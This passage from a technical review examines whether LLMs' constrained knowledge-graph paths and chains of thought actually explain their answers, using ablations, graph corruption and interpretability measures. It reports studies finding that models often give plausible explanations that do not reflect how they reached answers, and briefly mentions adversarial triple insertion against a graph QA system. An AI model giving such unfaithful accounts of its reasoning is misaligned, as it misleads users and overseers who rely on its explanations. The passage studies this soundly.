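Results with weaker second models give further evidence. Qwen2-7B answered 50.8% of WebQSP questions correctly by itself, and 86.3% when it received the trained model's output. Llama-3.1-8B went from 55.5% to 90.2%. The second models may not have known most of the additional answers, since they didn't produce them when asked directly. But the trained model's output includes hypothesis answers as well as paths, and Luo and colleagues report no run in which the second model was given only the answers. It may have reasoned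 from the paths or picked from the list of answers.

Removing the second model also lowered F1, though by less than removing the trained path-writing model did. F1 fell from 73.2 to 57.0 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 39.4 on CWQ. Most of the loss came from precision. On WebQSP, precision fell from 80.0 to 58.0 while recall fell only from 76.9 to 70.1, so the first model had already found most of the correct answers, along with many wrong ones.

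Luo and colleagues also tested GCR on three sets of questions it had not been trained on. With GCR, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 85% to 92% on FreebaseQA, which uses Freebase, from 79% to 85% on questions about everyday knowledge, and from 64% to 66% on medical questions. They used 100 questions from each set, so the medical gain is two questions. The comparison removes the whole graph system, not just the mask, so it can't show which part helped.

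### The same prompt with and without a mask

DoG gives a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues used models without further training, kept the prompts identical, and changed only the decoding. Both the constrained and unconstrained versions had the graph in the prompt and wrote a chain of triples before answering. A third version answered without writing a chain.

The experiments used WebQSP, CWQ and 2WikiMultihop, whose questions come with Wikipedia passages and need at least two hops. For 2WikiMultihop, the language model Gemma 2 extracted a graph from the passages, and the tested models received only that graph. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer was correct. DoG kept only one chain at a time in these runs.

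| Model | Test set | No chain | Chain, no mask | Chain with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebQSP | 87.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CWQ | 67.1 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2WikiMultihop | 54.6 | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WebQSP | 85.0 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CWQ | 60.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2WikiMultihop | 58.9 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | WebQSP | 88.7 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
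| Qwen 2.5 7B | CWQ | 67.4 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2WikiMultihop | 50.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

The mask improved all nine scores, by between 0.5 and 3.4 points. The smallest gain, Qwen's on WebQSP, amounts to about seven of the 1,542 questions and could easily be noise. The overall benefit is more convincing than any single figure because the gains are consistent across models and test sets.

Writing a chain at all made a much larger difference on 2WikiMultihop, where it raised accuracy by 21 to 29 points. The chain, or the extra computation of writing it, clearly helped the models answer those questions. On the other two sets, the chain added 2 to 7 points.

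The mask acts only on the triples, so it can change an answer only by changing the text before that answer. The net gain is therefore a lower bound on how often the chain influenced the answer. When the mask raises Llama's score on CWQ by 3.4 points, at least 3.4% of the answers must have changed because the chain changed. The true share could be much higher, since some answers may have changed from right to wrong, and many chains that the mask did not alter may also have influenced the answer.

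#### Well-formed chains that miss the annotated route

Li and colleagues compared the chains themselves on the 4,843 2WikiMultihop questions for which annotators had recorded the triples that lead to the answer. A triple is ill-formed if it is missing from the graph or is linked to neither the question nor an earlier triple. The last two columns give F1 scores for how closely the model's triples matched the annotated ones. All figures are percentages.

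| Model | Hops | Ill-formed, no mask | Match, no mask | Match with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 13.4 | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | More than 2 | 16.7 | 66.8 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 13.4 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | More than 2 | 11.3 | 68.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 12.6 | 75.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | More than 2 | 19.8 | 66.2 | 74.6 |

With the mask, no triples were ill-formed, but the match with the annotated chains was only 69% to 80%. Most of the shortfall must come from real, connected triples that the annotators did not use, or from annotated triples that the model left out. Some of these differences may be harmless, since another path can support the same answer.

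On the longer questions, the mask improved Gemma's match by only 0.7 points, even though it removed all the ill-formed triples, which had made up 11.3% of the total. In many cases it must have replaced an ill-formed triple with a well-formed one that was also off the annotated route. Llama's match improved by 13 points on questions of the same length, so the benefit depends on what the model generates once the mask has ruled out its top-ranked option.

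In some of these tests, the text a model reads also matters more than the mask. When Li and colleagues replaced DoG's usual list of triples with a smaller selection from GNN-RAG's trained retriever, accuracy rose by 7.5 to 10.7 points on CWQ but fell by 0.3 to 2.5 points on WebQSP. When they instead kept the mask but showed the model only the triples it could use next, Qwen lost 5 to 7 points, and the other two models lost less.

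#### The missing questions

All of DoG's results exclude questions whose answer was missing from the graph. Li and colleagues kept 1,542 WebQSP questions and 2,617 CWQ questions, while Luo and colleagues tested on 1,628 and 3,531, so the filter appears to have removed about a quarter of CWQ.

The filter suits a study of reasoning on graphs, but it removes the questions on which a mask is most likely to do harm. If the graph lacks the answer, an unconstrained model can write the missing fact from memory, while a constrained one has to write something else. The gains in the table therefore apply to graphs that contain the answer and may not hold on an incomplete graph.

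The filter was also fairly loose. It compared names, so it kept a question if the answer appeared anywhere in the graph, even if the facts connecting it to the question were irrelevant.

### Recommendations with false reasons

The largest effects on whether paths exist in the graph come from film and music recommendation. Balloccu and colleagues tested an earlier system, PLM, which writes a path from a user to a recommended item without a constraint. On the film data, 58% of its paths were still in the graph after one hop, 35% after two and 6% after three. On the music data, the figures were 65%, 24% and 10%. The first hop links a user to something they have watched or listened to, so PLM often got the user's own history wrong.

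The researchers then ran PLM and their own system, PEARLM, with and without a mask. The ranking score, NDCG, measures how high suitable items appear in a list of ten recommendations.

| System | Mask | Film ranking | Film paths in graph | Music ranking | Music paths in graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | Off | 0.27 | 6% | 0.28 | 10% |
| PLM | On | 0.27 | 100% | 0.28 | 100% |
| PEARLM | Off | 0.45 | 11% | 0.60 | 14% |
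| PEARLM | On | 0.44 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

The mask ensured that every path existed in the knowledge graph and barely changed the quality of the recommendations, with a loss of 0.01 for PEARLM on both datasets. PEARLM outperformed PLM mainly because it learns its own numerical representations of the entities and relations, whereas PLM starts with ready-made ones. When Balloccu and colleagues let PLM learn its own too, its ranking score rose from 0.27 to 0.40 on films and from 0.28 to 0.51 on music.

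In these systems, the recommendation is the last entity in the path, so it can't contradict the path the way "Mobile" contradicted "Tampa". Even so, a model that got nearly nine in ten paths wrong recommended films just as well as a model that got them all right. Evidently, it could choose a suitable film without a real path leading to it. With the mask on, it may still choose films in much the same way and only have to find a real path to them.

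#### Whether readers notice

Balloccu and colleagues showed 164 people explanations of film recommendations, and only 23.3% spotted the errors in them. Some explanations used accurate paths that the researchers had written, and others used false paths from PLM. The researchers warned one group, the "informed" participants, that explanations might contain errors, and gave the other, "blind" group no warning.

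In the blind group, 33.3% spotted the real errors, while 10.7% reported errors in accurate explanations. The informed group, which had been warned, did worse, with only 13.3% spotting the real errors and 22.0% reporting errors that weren't there.

Participants rated the false paths lower on some qualities. On a scale from 1 to 3, the blind group gave accurate paths 2.08 for trust and false ones 1.51. But the same group rated the false paths as more transparent (2.00) than a plain explanation that only named a film the user had watched (1.66). The accurate paths were handwritten and the false ones came from a model, so differences in wording may have affected these ratings.

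The survey supports using a program to check that each link in a path is in the knowledge graph, whatever role the path played in producing the recommendation. Without this check, people who can't spot a false link by reading it have no protection from it.

### Newer models

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and PEARLM is based on GPT-2, from 2019. Newer models may recall more facts, so they could leave the graph less often and also depend less on the path. One test on a newer model used a related task, so it doesn't establish how large either effect would be.

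*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions about cause and effect. The model first writes a graph of which variables may cause which, then uses that graph in a second turn. Constraining the format raised the share of cases with a usable graph from 74.5% to 97.2%. Among the usable graphs, 81.1% met the rules for a valid causal graph without the constraint and 79.0% with it. Multiplying the two rates gives valid graphs in about 60% of all cases without the constraint and 77% with it, so the improvement came from getting a usable graph more often. A path mask similarly guarantees the form of a chain but not that the chain is the right one.

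*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) helps explain why a mask might raise accuracy. It restricted answers, not paths, to about 3.6 million entities from YAGO, another knowledge graph. F1 rose from 20.8 to 29.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.3 to 35.8 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The list of entities was the same for every question, so it gave the models no hint about which one was correct. They must have already had some of this knowledge but failed to express it as a valid name. Shorter lists, chosen separately for each question, raised the scores to 33.0 and 46.0 respectively.

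A path mask may raise accuracy by steering the model to a name it has partly memorized, so higher accuracy under a mask does not prove that the model got the answer from the graph.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly with the mask on. The first has those 70 answers stored in its weights and would give them whatever path it wrote, while the second has none of them stored and copies each answer from the end of its path. When the researchers switch off the mask, half of each model's paths no longer match the graph. The first model still gets 70 right, and so does the second if its errors are confined to the middle of the path, as with a wrong mediator identifier.

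In both models, membership would fall from 100% to 50% and accuracy would not change. The path explains only the second model's answers, but these scores are not enough to distinguish the two models.

The mask is a poor tool for testing whether an answer comes from the path or from the model's memory, because it usually makes the path more accurate. If the model knows the right answer, its memory and the corrected path will tend to agree. They conflict when the path is wrong, as happened by accident in the unconstrained run on JaMarcus Russell. To see which source a model follows across many questions, researchers have to create such conflicts deliberately, by changing the path or the graph and leaving the model free to answer.

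## Experiments that change the graph or the path

If a model takes its answer from the path it has written, changing the path should change the answer in a predictable way. Suppose a model has written a path from JaMarcus Russell to Mobile, and a researcher replaces "Mobile" with "Tampa" before the model answers. If the model then answers "Tampa", the path influenced the answer. If it answers "Chicago", the result shows only that the edit disturbed the model, which almost any change to the text could do.

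An answer of "Mobile" is harder to interpret. The model may not use its paths at all, or it may normally use them but rely on its memory when the two disagree. The edit may also have missed the part of the path the model uses, since a model that copies the last entity won't respond to a change in the middle. This answer also wouldn't prove that the original path had no influence, because the path and the model's memory both led to Mobile before the edit, and either could have been enough.

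### Corrupting every triple

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained models on an intact graph, froze them, and then tested them on a graph in which every triple had been a target for corruption. Two of the models, RN and MHGRN, answered multiple-choice questions with the help of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. Two others, KGCN and RippleNet, recommended music and films. The researchers corrupted the graphs in five ways:

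- **Relation swapping** exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen triples.
- **Relation replacement** gives a triple the relation that a scoring program considers least likely for its two entities.
- **Edge rewiring** replaces the tail entity with one that has no link to the head.
- **Edge deletion** removes all but ten triples.
- **Learned replacement** uses reinforcement learning to choose new relations that make the graph less like the original while keeping the model's score high.

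The table gives the percentage accuracy on two sets of questions. In the last row, the researchers left the graph unchanged but replaced the model's numerical summary of it with zeros.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Intact | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
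| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Edges rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned replacement | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Summary set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the models did about as well with ten triples as with the whole graph, so their advantage over a model with no graph can't have come from the graph's facts. More than half of that advantage remained even when the summary contained nothing. Perhaps training with a graph improved the part of the model that processes text.

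Raman and colleagues conclude that extensive corruption of the graph has "little to no effect on performance", but this overstates their results on CommonsenseQA. The graph added less than four points there, and all four simple corruption methods eliminated that gain. Learned replacement preserved about half of it, but that method searches for corruptions that do little harm to performance. Together, these results show that a model can do well with some nonsensical graphs, but not with all of them.

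Changing the relations made almost no difference to the recommenders. Rewiring the links hurt RippleNet but hardly affected KGCN, and deleting them reduced both models to roughly the level of a model with no graph, or below it. RippleNet evidently used information about which items were connected, but little information about how they were connected.

Three people also rated the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily on questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the intact graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense and only 0.08 to 0.11 for relevance to the question. Paths from the learned-replacement graph scored about the same for relevance, at 0.10 to 0.12. The raters agreed only slightly, but they clearly found little use in either kind of path.

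Unlike GCR and DoG, these models never write a path. They turn the question, a possible answer and the nearby part of the graph into lists of numbers and compute a score for each answer. Researchers then present the most heavily weighted path as the explanation. A constrained language model's written path can affect the answer more directly, so we can't tell from the study whether GCR's paths matter. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a graph helps a model because of the facts it contains.

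### Removing the facts that lead to the answer

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) altered graphs that six language models read as text in their prompts. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and newer releases have since overtaken them all. For each of 125 questions about Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, Canedo used the reference database query to find the triples that lead to the answer, then added other real triples about nearby entities to reach a total of 50.

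One experiment on four of the models kept the answer path and replaced the triples around it with facts about an unrelated question. Replacing all the surrounding triples changed F1 by only 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1. Memory doesn't seem to explain this, because the change was also close to zero on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph. However, the answer path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so only about half of the prompt was irrelevant even when all the surrounding triples were replaced.

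Extra paths in a trie may still be harmful. GCR's scores on WebQSP fell when Luo and colleagues lengthened the paths beyond two hops. Every extra path in a GCR trie starts at an entity in the question, so it is easier to mistake for a relevant one than Canedo's unrelated triples, which were about other entities.

In a second experiment, Canedo replaced all of a question's triples with those from another question, which removed the answer path. Canedo told the models in the strict prompt to answer using only the provided facts and to list the triples they used, and invited them in the permissive prompt to combine the facts with their own knowledge.

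| Facts in the prompt | F1, strict prompt | F1, permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own triples | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's triples | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | not tested |

Removing the path eliminated most of the models' gain from the graph. Under the strict prompt, they mostly declined to answer, as instructed. Under the permissive prompt, nearly all of the remaining F1 of 0.231 came from memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions that a model could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest.

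When given no facts and told to answer to the best of their knowledge, the models scored 0.299 on average, 0.068 higher than with the wrong triples. Wrong facts may suppress a model's recall, but the two conditions also used different prompts, and the wording could account for some or all of the gap. The direction of the gap also varied by model. GPT-5's score rose from 0.334 with no facts to 0.387 with the wrong ones, while Haiku 4.5's fell to 0.027.

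#### A retraction and a scoring problem

Canedo had earlier concluded that graph facts harm reasoning over longer paths, and retracts that finding in the paper. In the original comparison, models with the graph got a strict prompt to use only the provided facts, while models without it could answer from memory. Canedo attributed the resulting difference to the graph, which appeared to lower F1 by 0.338 on four-hop questions. With the strict prompt in both conditions, the graph raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three. F1 was also 0.147 higher with the graph at four hops, but this could be chance because there were only 12 questions.

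A second problem is that these data can't show how the strict instruction affects scores when the graph is correct, because the result depends on how the scoring program reads the answers. The strict prompt requires a line that begins with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt allows ordinary prose. The program looks for that line and uses a backup method if it can't find one. The permissive prompt scores 0.045 higher with the backup switched on, but the strict prompt scores 0.039 higher with it off, and both differences are statistically significant.

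Any comparison of a constrained model with an unconstrained one could have the same problem, because a mask also changes the format of the output. DoG's experiments reduce this risk by using the same prompt and chain format with and without the mask.

Canedo also asked the model for the evidence before the answer, the order that GCR and DoG use. The share of cited triples that matched the supplied facts rose by 0.028, but answer F1 fell by 0.021.

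### Keeping the entities and shuffling the relations

Replacing a whole set of triples removes both the names of the relevant entities and the relations between them. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) tested the entities and relations separately. They asked three models to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery research. Each problem came with a graph of 15 to 18 triples about things like the cause of a failure and a possible treatment. Some prompts contained the real graph, some a random graph from another problem, and some a shuffled graph with the right entities but the relations in the wrong places.

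The first results column shows how much larger a share of the supplied graph's entities a model used when the graph was real rather than random. The second shows how much better the wording of the model's proposal reflected the supplied relations when they were real rather than shuffled. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Entities, real minus random | Relations, real minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|
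| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.290 | +0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.038 | +0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.008 | −0.080 |

Only Gemini clearly used both the relevant entities and the relations between them. The differences for Llama, and the entity difference for Mistral, could be due to chance. Mistral scored higher with shuffled relations than with real ones, although the paper's discussion describes the shuffling as harmful to Mistral's performance.

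The relation score is a crude keyword match that counts words like "because" or "via" as signs that the proposal describes a mechanism. The task also has no single correct answer and no path to follow. Still, the results suggest that a model can take names from a graph without using what the graph records about them. A model that did this with a constrained path might copy the last entity regardless of the relations.

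### Graphs that contradict the model's memory

To find out whether a model follows the graph or its memory, researchers can make the two conflict. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,028 questions about Wikidata. One question is which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. In the intact graph, a path runs from Paris to France to the euro. The researchers made four altered versions of the graph. One replaces the euro with the French franc and leaves the rest of the path unchanged, another breaks the path by removing a triple, and the other two add distracting entities.

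The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read the graph in its prompt and chose among four options: the true answer, the replacement, "Insufficient information to answer", and another entity. For each question, the options and their order stayed the same. With the intact graph, the model chose the true answer 60.9% of the time. When the graph contained the replacement, it chose the replacement 42.4% of the time.

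If the model had relied only on the graph, these two figures should have been similar, because a path to the franc is as easy to read as a path to the euro. The 18.5-point gap therefore suggests that memory, or a sense of which answers were plausible, sometimes kept the model from following the altered path. But 42.4% is far more than we would expect from a model that ignored the graph and knew the true answers. Some of those choices may have been lucky guesses, and the published scores don't show how often the model chose the true answer rather than one of the other two options.

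When the path was cut, the model correctly chose "Insufficient information" 54.6% of the time. Nearly all the cut graphs contained a label for an unknown entity, which may have made the missing link easier to notice.

Pham and colleagues also trained a small network to mark the facts most relevant to each question. With these marks, the model followed the replacement 7.6 points more often, but it recognised a cut path 8 points less often. The marks made the model rely more on the marked facts, even when those facts no longer led to an answer. A path constraint could have a similar effect when the graph lacks the answer.

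Earlier studies measured the same conflict with passages of text. According to Canedo, Wu and colleagues found that models followed retrieved text over their own knowledge about 60% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found that models kept to their memory in more than 80% of cases involving popular entities. Canedo also cites an attack by Zhao and colleagues on RoG, which generates text without a path constraint. They added misleading triples to the graph, which reduced RoG's F1 from 70% to 38%.

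### Editing a chain of thought

Researchers have run similar tests on ordinary chains of thought since 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues edited the chain itself. In one test, they cut the chain short and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer was the same as after the full chain, the missing steps weren't needed. In another, they inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed to match.

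Turpin and colleagues, also in 2023, left the chain unedited and added a hint to the question, such as a cue that favours one of the options. If the hint changes the answer but the chain never mentions it, the chain omits part of what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied this idea to reasoning models, which are newer models that learn to write long chains. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, cite this paper and two others from 2025 as evidence that such models often give plausible explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers.

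Han and colleagues then tested twelve open reasoning models with inserted errors, using 7,186 problems in areas that included mathematics, code, logic and law. Another model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer to each problem. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They counted a result as faithful only if it met three conditions:

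1. In the original run, the reasoning and the answer agree.
2. In the edited run, the inserted argument, the new reasoning and the answer agree, or the model points out what it is rejecting and why.
3. The insertion changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful, most of them because they failed the second condition. For example, a model might accept the flawed argument and then give the right answer without explaining the switch, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. Similarly, in the unconstrained run on Russell, the path contains Tampa but the answer is Mobile.

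The 49.7% counted as unfaithful includes many results in which the reasoning did influence the answer but the text contained a contradiction, so it is not the share of answers that the reasoning failed to influence. Under the published formula, a model also fails the third condition if it openly rejects the inserted error and returns to its original conclusion, although most people would call that good reasoning.

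The rate of faithful results ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and model size had no consistent effect. The rate was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%), and highest for legal questions (70%). Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered it from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues suggest that this training mainly rewards a correct final answer and does little to reward reasoning that agrees with it. After they adjusted for differences between models and tasks, accuracy was not clearly related to faithfulness.

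### When the model had to write the chain

A constrained path resembles an inserted argument because both can contain text that the model would not have written on its own. In the example with five triples, the mask forced the model to write "Mobile" where it would otherwise have written "Tampa". Han and colleagues' results suggest that models sometimes abandon such text without comment, so a constrained model could write one city and answer with another.

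The rates probably don't apply to GCR or DoG. A reasoning model can continue for thousands of words after an inserted error, so it has many chances to correct it. GCR's model writes its answer straight after the path, and its training may have taught it to copy the path's last entity, which would make it follow an altered path more often than a general reasoning model would. DoG uses models without this training and lets them comment after each triple, so they are probably less likely to copy the last entity and have more chances to correct a step.

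Cutting the chain short is a less useful test for graph paths. Many paths have only one hop, and cutting a one-hop path before its last entity leaves the model with little more than the question. GCR's model was also never trained on an unfinished path followed by an answer, so a wrong answer might be due only to the unfamiliar format.

A constrained path can't mention a hint in the prompt, even if the hint influenced the model's answer. Suppose the prompt contains a note that a professor thinks the answer is Tampa. An ordinary chain of thought can mention the note, but the mask limits a constrained path to triples in the graph, and the note isn't one of them. For the same reason, the path can never show that the model simply remembered the answer.

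### Swapping a constrained path

The most direct test for a constrained decoder is to let the model complete its path, swap in another valid path that ends at a different entity, and check whether the answer changes to match. The answer can still differ from the new path because, as Liu and colleagues note, GCR's constraint doesn't cover the hypothesis answer. No published study appears to have run this test on a constrained decoder. *GRACE* comes closest, but its model reads an altered graph and picks from a list instead of writing a path.

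If the replacement path is irrelevant to the question, a model that keeps its original answer may still have processed the path correctly and rejected it. For example, the path from Russell to the Raiders is valid, but the model should not answer "Raiders" when asked where he is from, because playing for a team is irrelevant to that question. To avoid this problem, a researcher can keep the relations the same and change only the entity they lead to, such as by editing the graph so that Russell was born in Tampa. Questions with several correct answers, which make up almost half of WebQSP, provide such pairs of paths without any editing. If an actor appeared in ten films, the paths to all ten use the same relation.

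Combining different swaps can also show how a path has its effect. The table gives the answers we would expect from three imaginary models.

| Path shown to the model | Uses the relations | Copies the last entity | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, born in, Tampa | Tampa | Tampa | Mobile |
| Russell, played for, Raiders | not Raiders | Raiders | Mobile |
| Russell, visited, Mobile | uncertain | Mobile | Mobile |

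The first swap separates the model that relies on memory from the other two, and the second separates the model that copies from the one that reads the relations. The third swap alone can't distinguish copying from memory.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) edits graphs written as logic puzzles, in which sentences such as "Every u is a v" together describe a network of categories. A program changes one sentence and accepts the edit only if a search confirms that the new answer can be reached and the old one can no longer be reached by any route. This produced 405 pairs of puzzles. Researchers need the same check if they edit a knowledge graph and let a constrained decoder write a new path, because the model could otherwise reach the original answer by a different route.

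#### A worked example

Suppose researchers test 200 questions on which the same relations can lead to a different entity. They proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model each question without a graph or a path, and record whether it answers correctly.
2. Let it write a constrained path and an answer as usual.
3. Replace the path with one that has the same relations but a different last entity, and let it answer again.
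4. As a control, put the original path back in the same way and check that the original answer returns.

Suppose that with its own paths the model gets 186 answers right, or 93%. These are invented counts for what happens after the swap.

| Without a path, the model is | Questions | New last entity | Original answer | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 30 | 84 | 6 |
| Wrong | 80 | 68 | 4 | 8 |
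| All | 200 | 98 | 88 | 14 |

The answer follows the path in 49% of cases overall, but the rate is 85% when the model couldn't answer unaided and only 25% when it could. The paths would be good explanations of the answers in the first group and doubtful ones in the second, although a reader couldn't tell the two groups apart from the paths alone.

The overall figure also depends on how many of the questions the model can already answer. With the same two rates, it would be 37% on a test set where the model can already answer four fifths of the questions, and 73% on one where it can answer a fifth. Newer models can already answer more questions, so their overall figure could fall even if both rates stayed the same.

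For the 84 answers that stayed the same, comparing probabilities can reveal an influence that was too weak to change the answer. If *w* is the original path, *w′* the replacement and *e′* the new last entity, the effect of the swap on question *q* is

Δ = *P*(*e′* | *q*, *w′*) − *P*(*e′* | *q*, *w*).

If the swap raises the probability of answering "Tampa" from 0.01 to 0.30, Δ is 0.29. The path has had a substantial effect, even though the model may still answer "Mobile".

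Asking the question without a path is an imperfect test of what the model knows, because a model can fail to recall a name and then recognise it in a path. Training a model on an invented graph would give researchers more control, because they would know which facts it had seen. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses this approach for a related task, in which a model learns an invented graph and then has to answer as if a new relation in the prompt belonged to it.

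#### Adapting the test to each system

With DoG, researchers need to change the list of triples in the prompt as well as the chain, because the model could otherwise find the original answer in the list.

GCR's second model needs its own test, even if the first model follows every path. Swapping the paths while keeping the hypothesis answers would show whether the second model uses the paths. Swapping only the answers would show whether it picks from them.

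Swapping a finished path would show nothing new about PEARLM, or about CCoR when a database query computes the whole answer, because both would pass this test automatically.

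## Measurements inside the model

Swapping a path can show that the answer follows it, but not why the model wrote the original path. If a model first guessed "Mobile" for JaMarcus Russell and then wrote a path to fit, swapping the path would still change the answer as long as the model copied the path's last entity. To detect an early guess, researchers have to examine the model's internal state before the path begins. Internal measurements could also show which of the path's tokens, if any, the answer draws on.

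A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an attention weight measures how much one token draws from another. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the final answer, from hidden states. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different run and measures how much the output changes. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) recounts that researchers have used patching to study how models recall facts and track entities. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that contributed to an output and how they affected one another.

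### Attention to the shortest path

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, December 2025) studied how models process graph facts in a prompt. This is not the group that developed DoG. The models didn't write paths and their output wasn't constrained, so the results don't carry over directly to GCR or DoG.

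The questions were one-hop film questions from the MetaQA dataset. Each prompt included about 20 triples, among them every triple on a shortest path from the question's entity to a correct answer. For the main analysis, Llama-2-7B answered 5,000 questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it overlapped too little with the expected answer.

The Path Reliance Degree (PRD) measures how much more attention the answer pays to the shortest path than to everything else. Let *S* be the tokens of the shortest-path triples, and let *α*(*S*) and *α*(not *S*) be the shares of an answer token's attention that go to those tokens and to all others. Then

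PRD = average of [*α*(*S*) − *α*(not *S*)],

taken over all answer tokens, layers and attention heads, which are the parallel units that compute attention. It runs from −1 to 1.

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how closely the hidden states of the answer resemble the model's representations of the facts. If *h*ₜ is the hidden state of answer token *t*, *g*ᵢ represents triple *i*, and the answer has *T* tokens, then

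SAS = (1/*T*) Σₜ maxᵢ cos(*h*ₜ, *g*ᵢ).

The triples here are those on the shortest path and some neighbouring triples. The cosine of two vectors is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

On average, hallucinated answers had a slightly higher PRD than correct ones (by 0.18 standard deviations) and a clearly lower SAS (by 0.60). Li, Han and colleagues suggest that a model with a high PRD relies too heavily on a familiar-looking path and underuses other relevant facts. But in a one-hop question, the shortest path is the fact that answers it. The link might instead be explained by questions with many correct answers. These have more shortest-path triples, which could raise PRD, and may also be harder to answer fully.

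The researchers also split the answers at the median of each measure. The table gives the share of hallucinations in each group.

| | High SAS | Low SAS |
|---|---|---|
| High PRD | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low PRD | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Heavy reliance on the path was associated with more hallucinations only when SAS was high. When SAS was low, answers that relied less on the path were wrong twice as often as those that relied more on it. The high and low groups barely differed in how much they used the path, with average PRDs of about 0.75 and 0.70, which correspond to roughly 88% and 85% of attention.

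Li, Han and colleagues then trained a program to detect hallucinations. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. PRD alone reached 0.55 for Llama-2-7B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, SAS alone reached 0.63 for both, and the two together reached 0.66 and 0.67. The full detector reached 0.83 and 0.85, but those scores depended on surface cues such as the answer's length and the number of commas. Both internal measures require the shortest path to the correct answer, which a system in ordinary use wouldn't have.

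Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of cause. An attention weight doesn't show what information passes between two tokens or whether later layers use it. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "Mobile" also contains information from the question, so a token that attends to that position may be receiving information other than the city's name. Averaging over every head can hide the few heads that affect the answer. A constrained model could therefore attend heavily to the end of its path and still get the answer from memory.

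### Making both hops without writing them

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin" without writing "Texas". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so the internal step through the state affected the answer. A shortcut that bypassed this step was also active.

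The swap is better evidence than the attribution graph, because the graph describes a simplified replacement for the model and treats the attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. However, the result does not depend on one model, since *ADAG* (2026) notes that another group found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model belongs to the same family as one of the models that Luo and colleagues trained for GCR.

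A correct answer alone doesn't show that a model has made two hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, point out that the model can associate the first entity with the answer directly if the two appeared together in the training text, so they left out questions where this might have happened. The distinction matters little for a graph path, because in both cases the model can have the answer before it writes the first triple.

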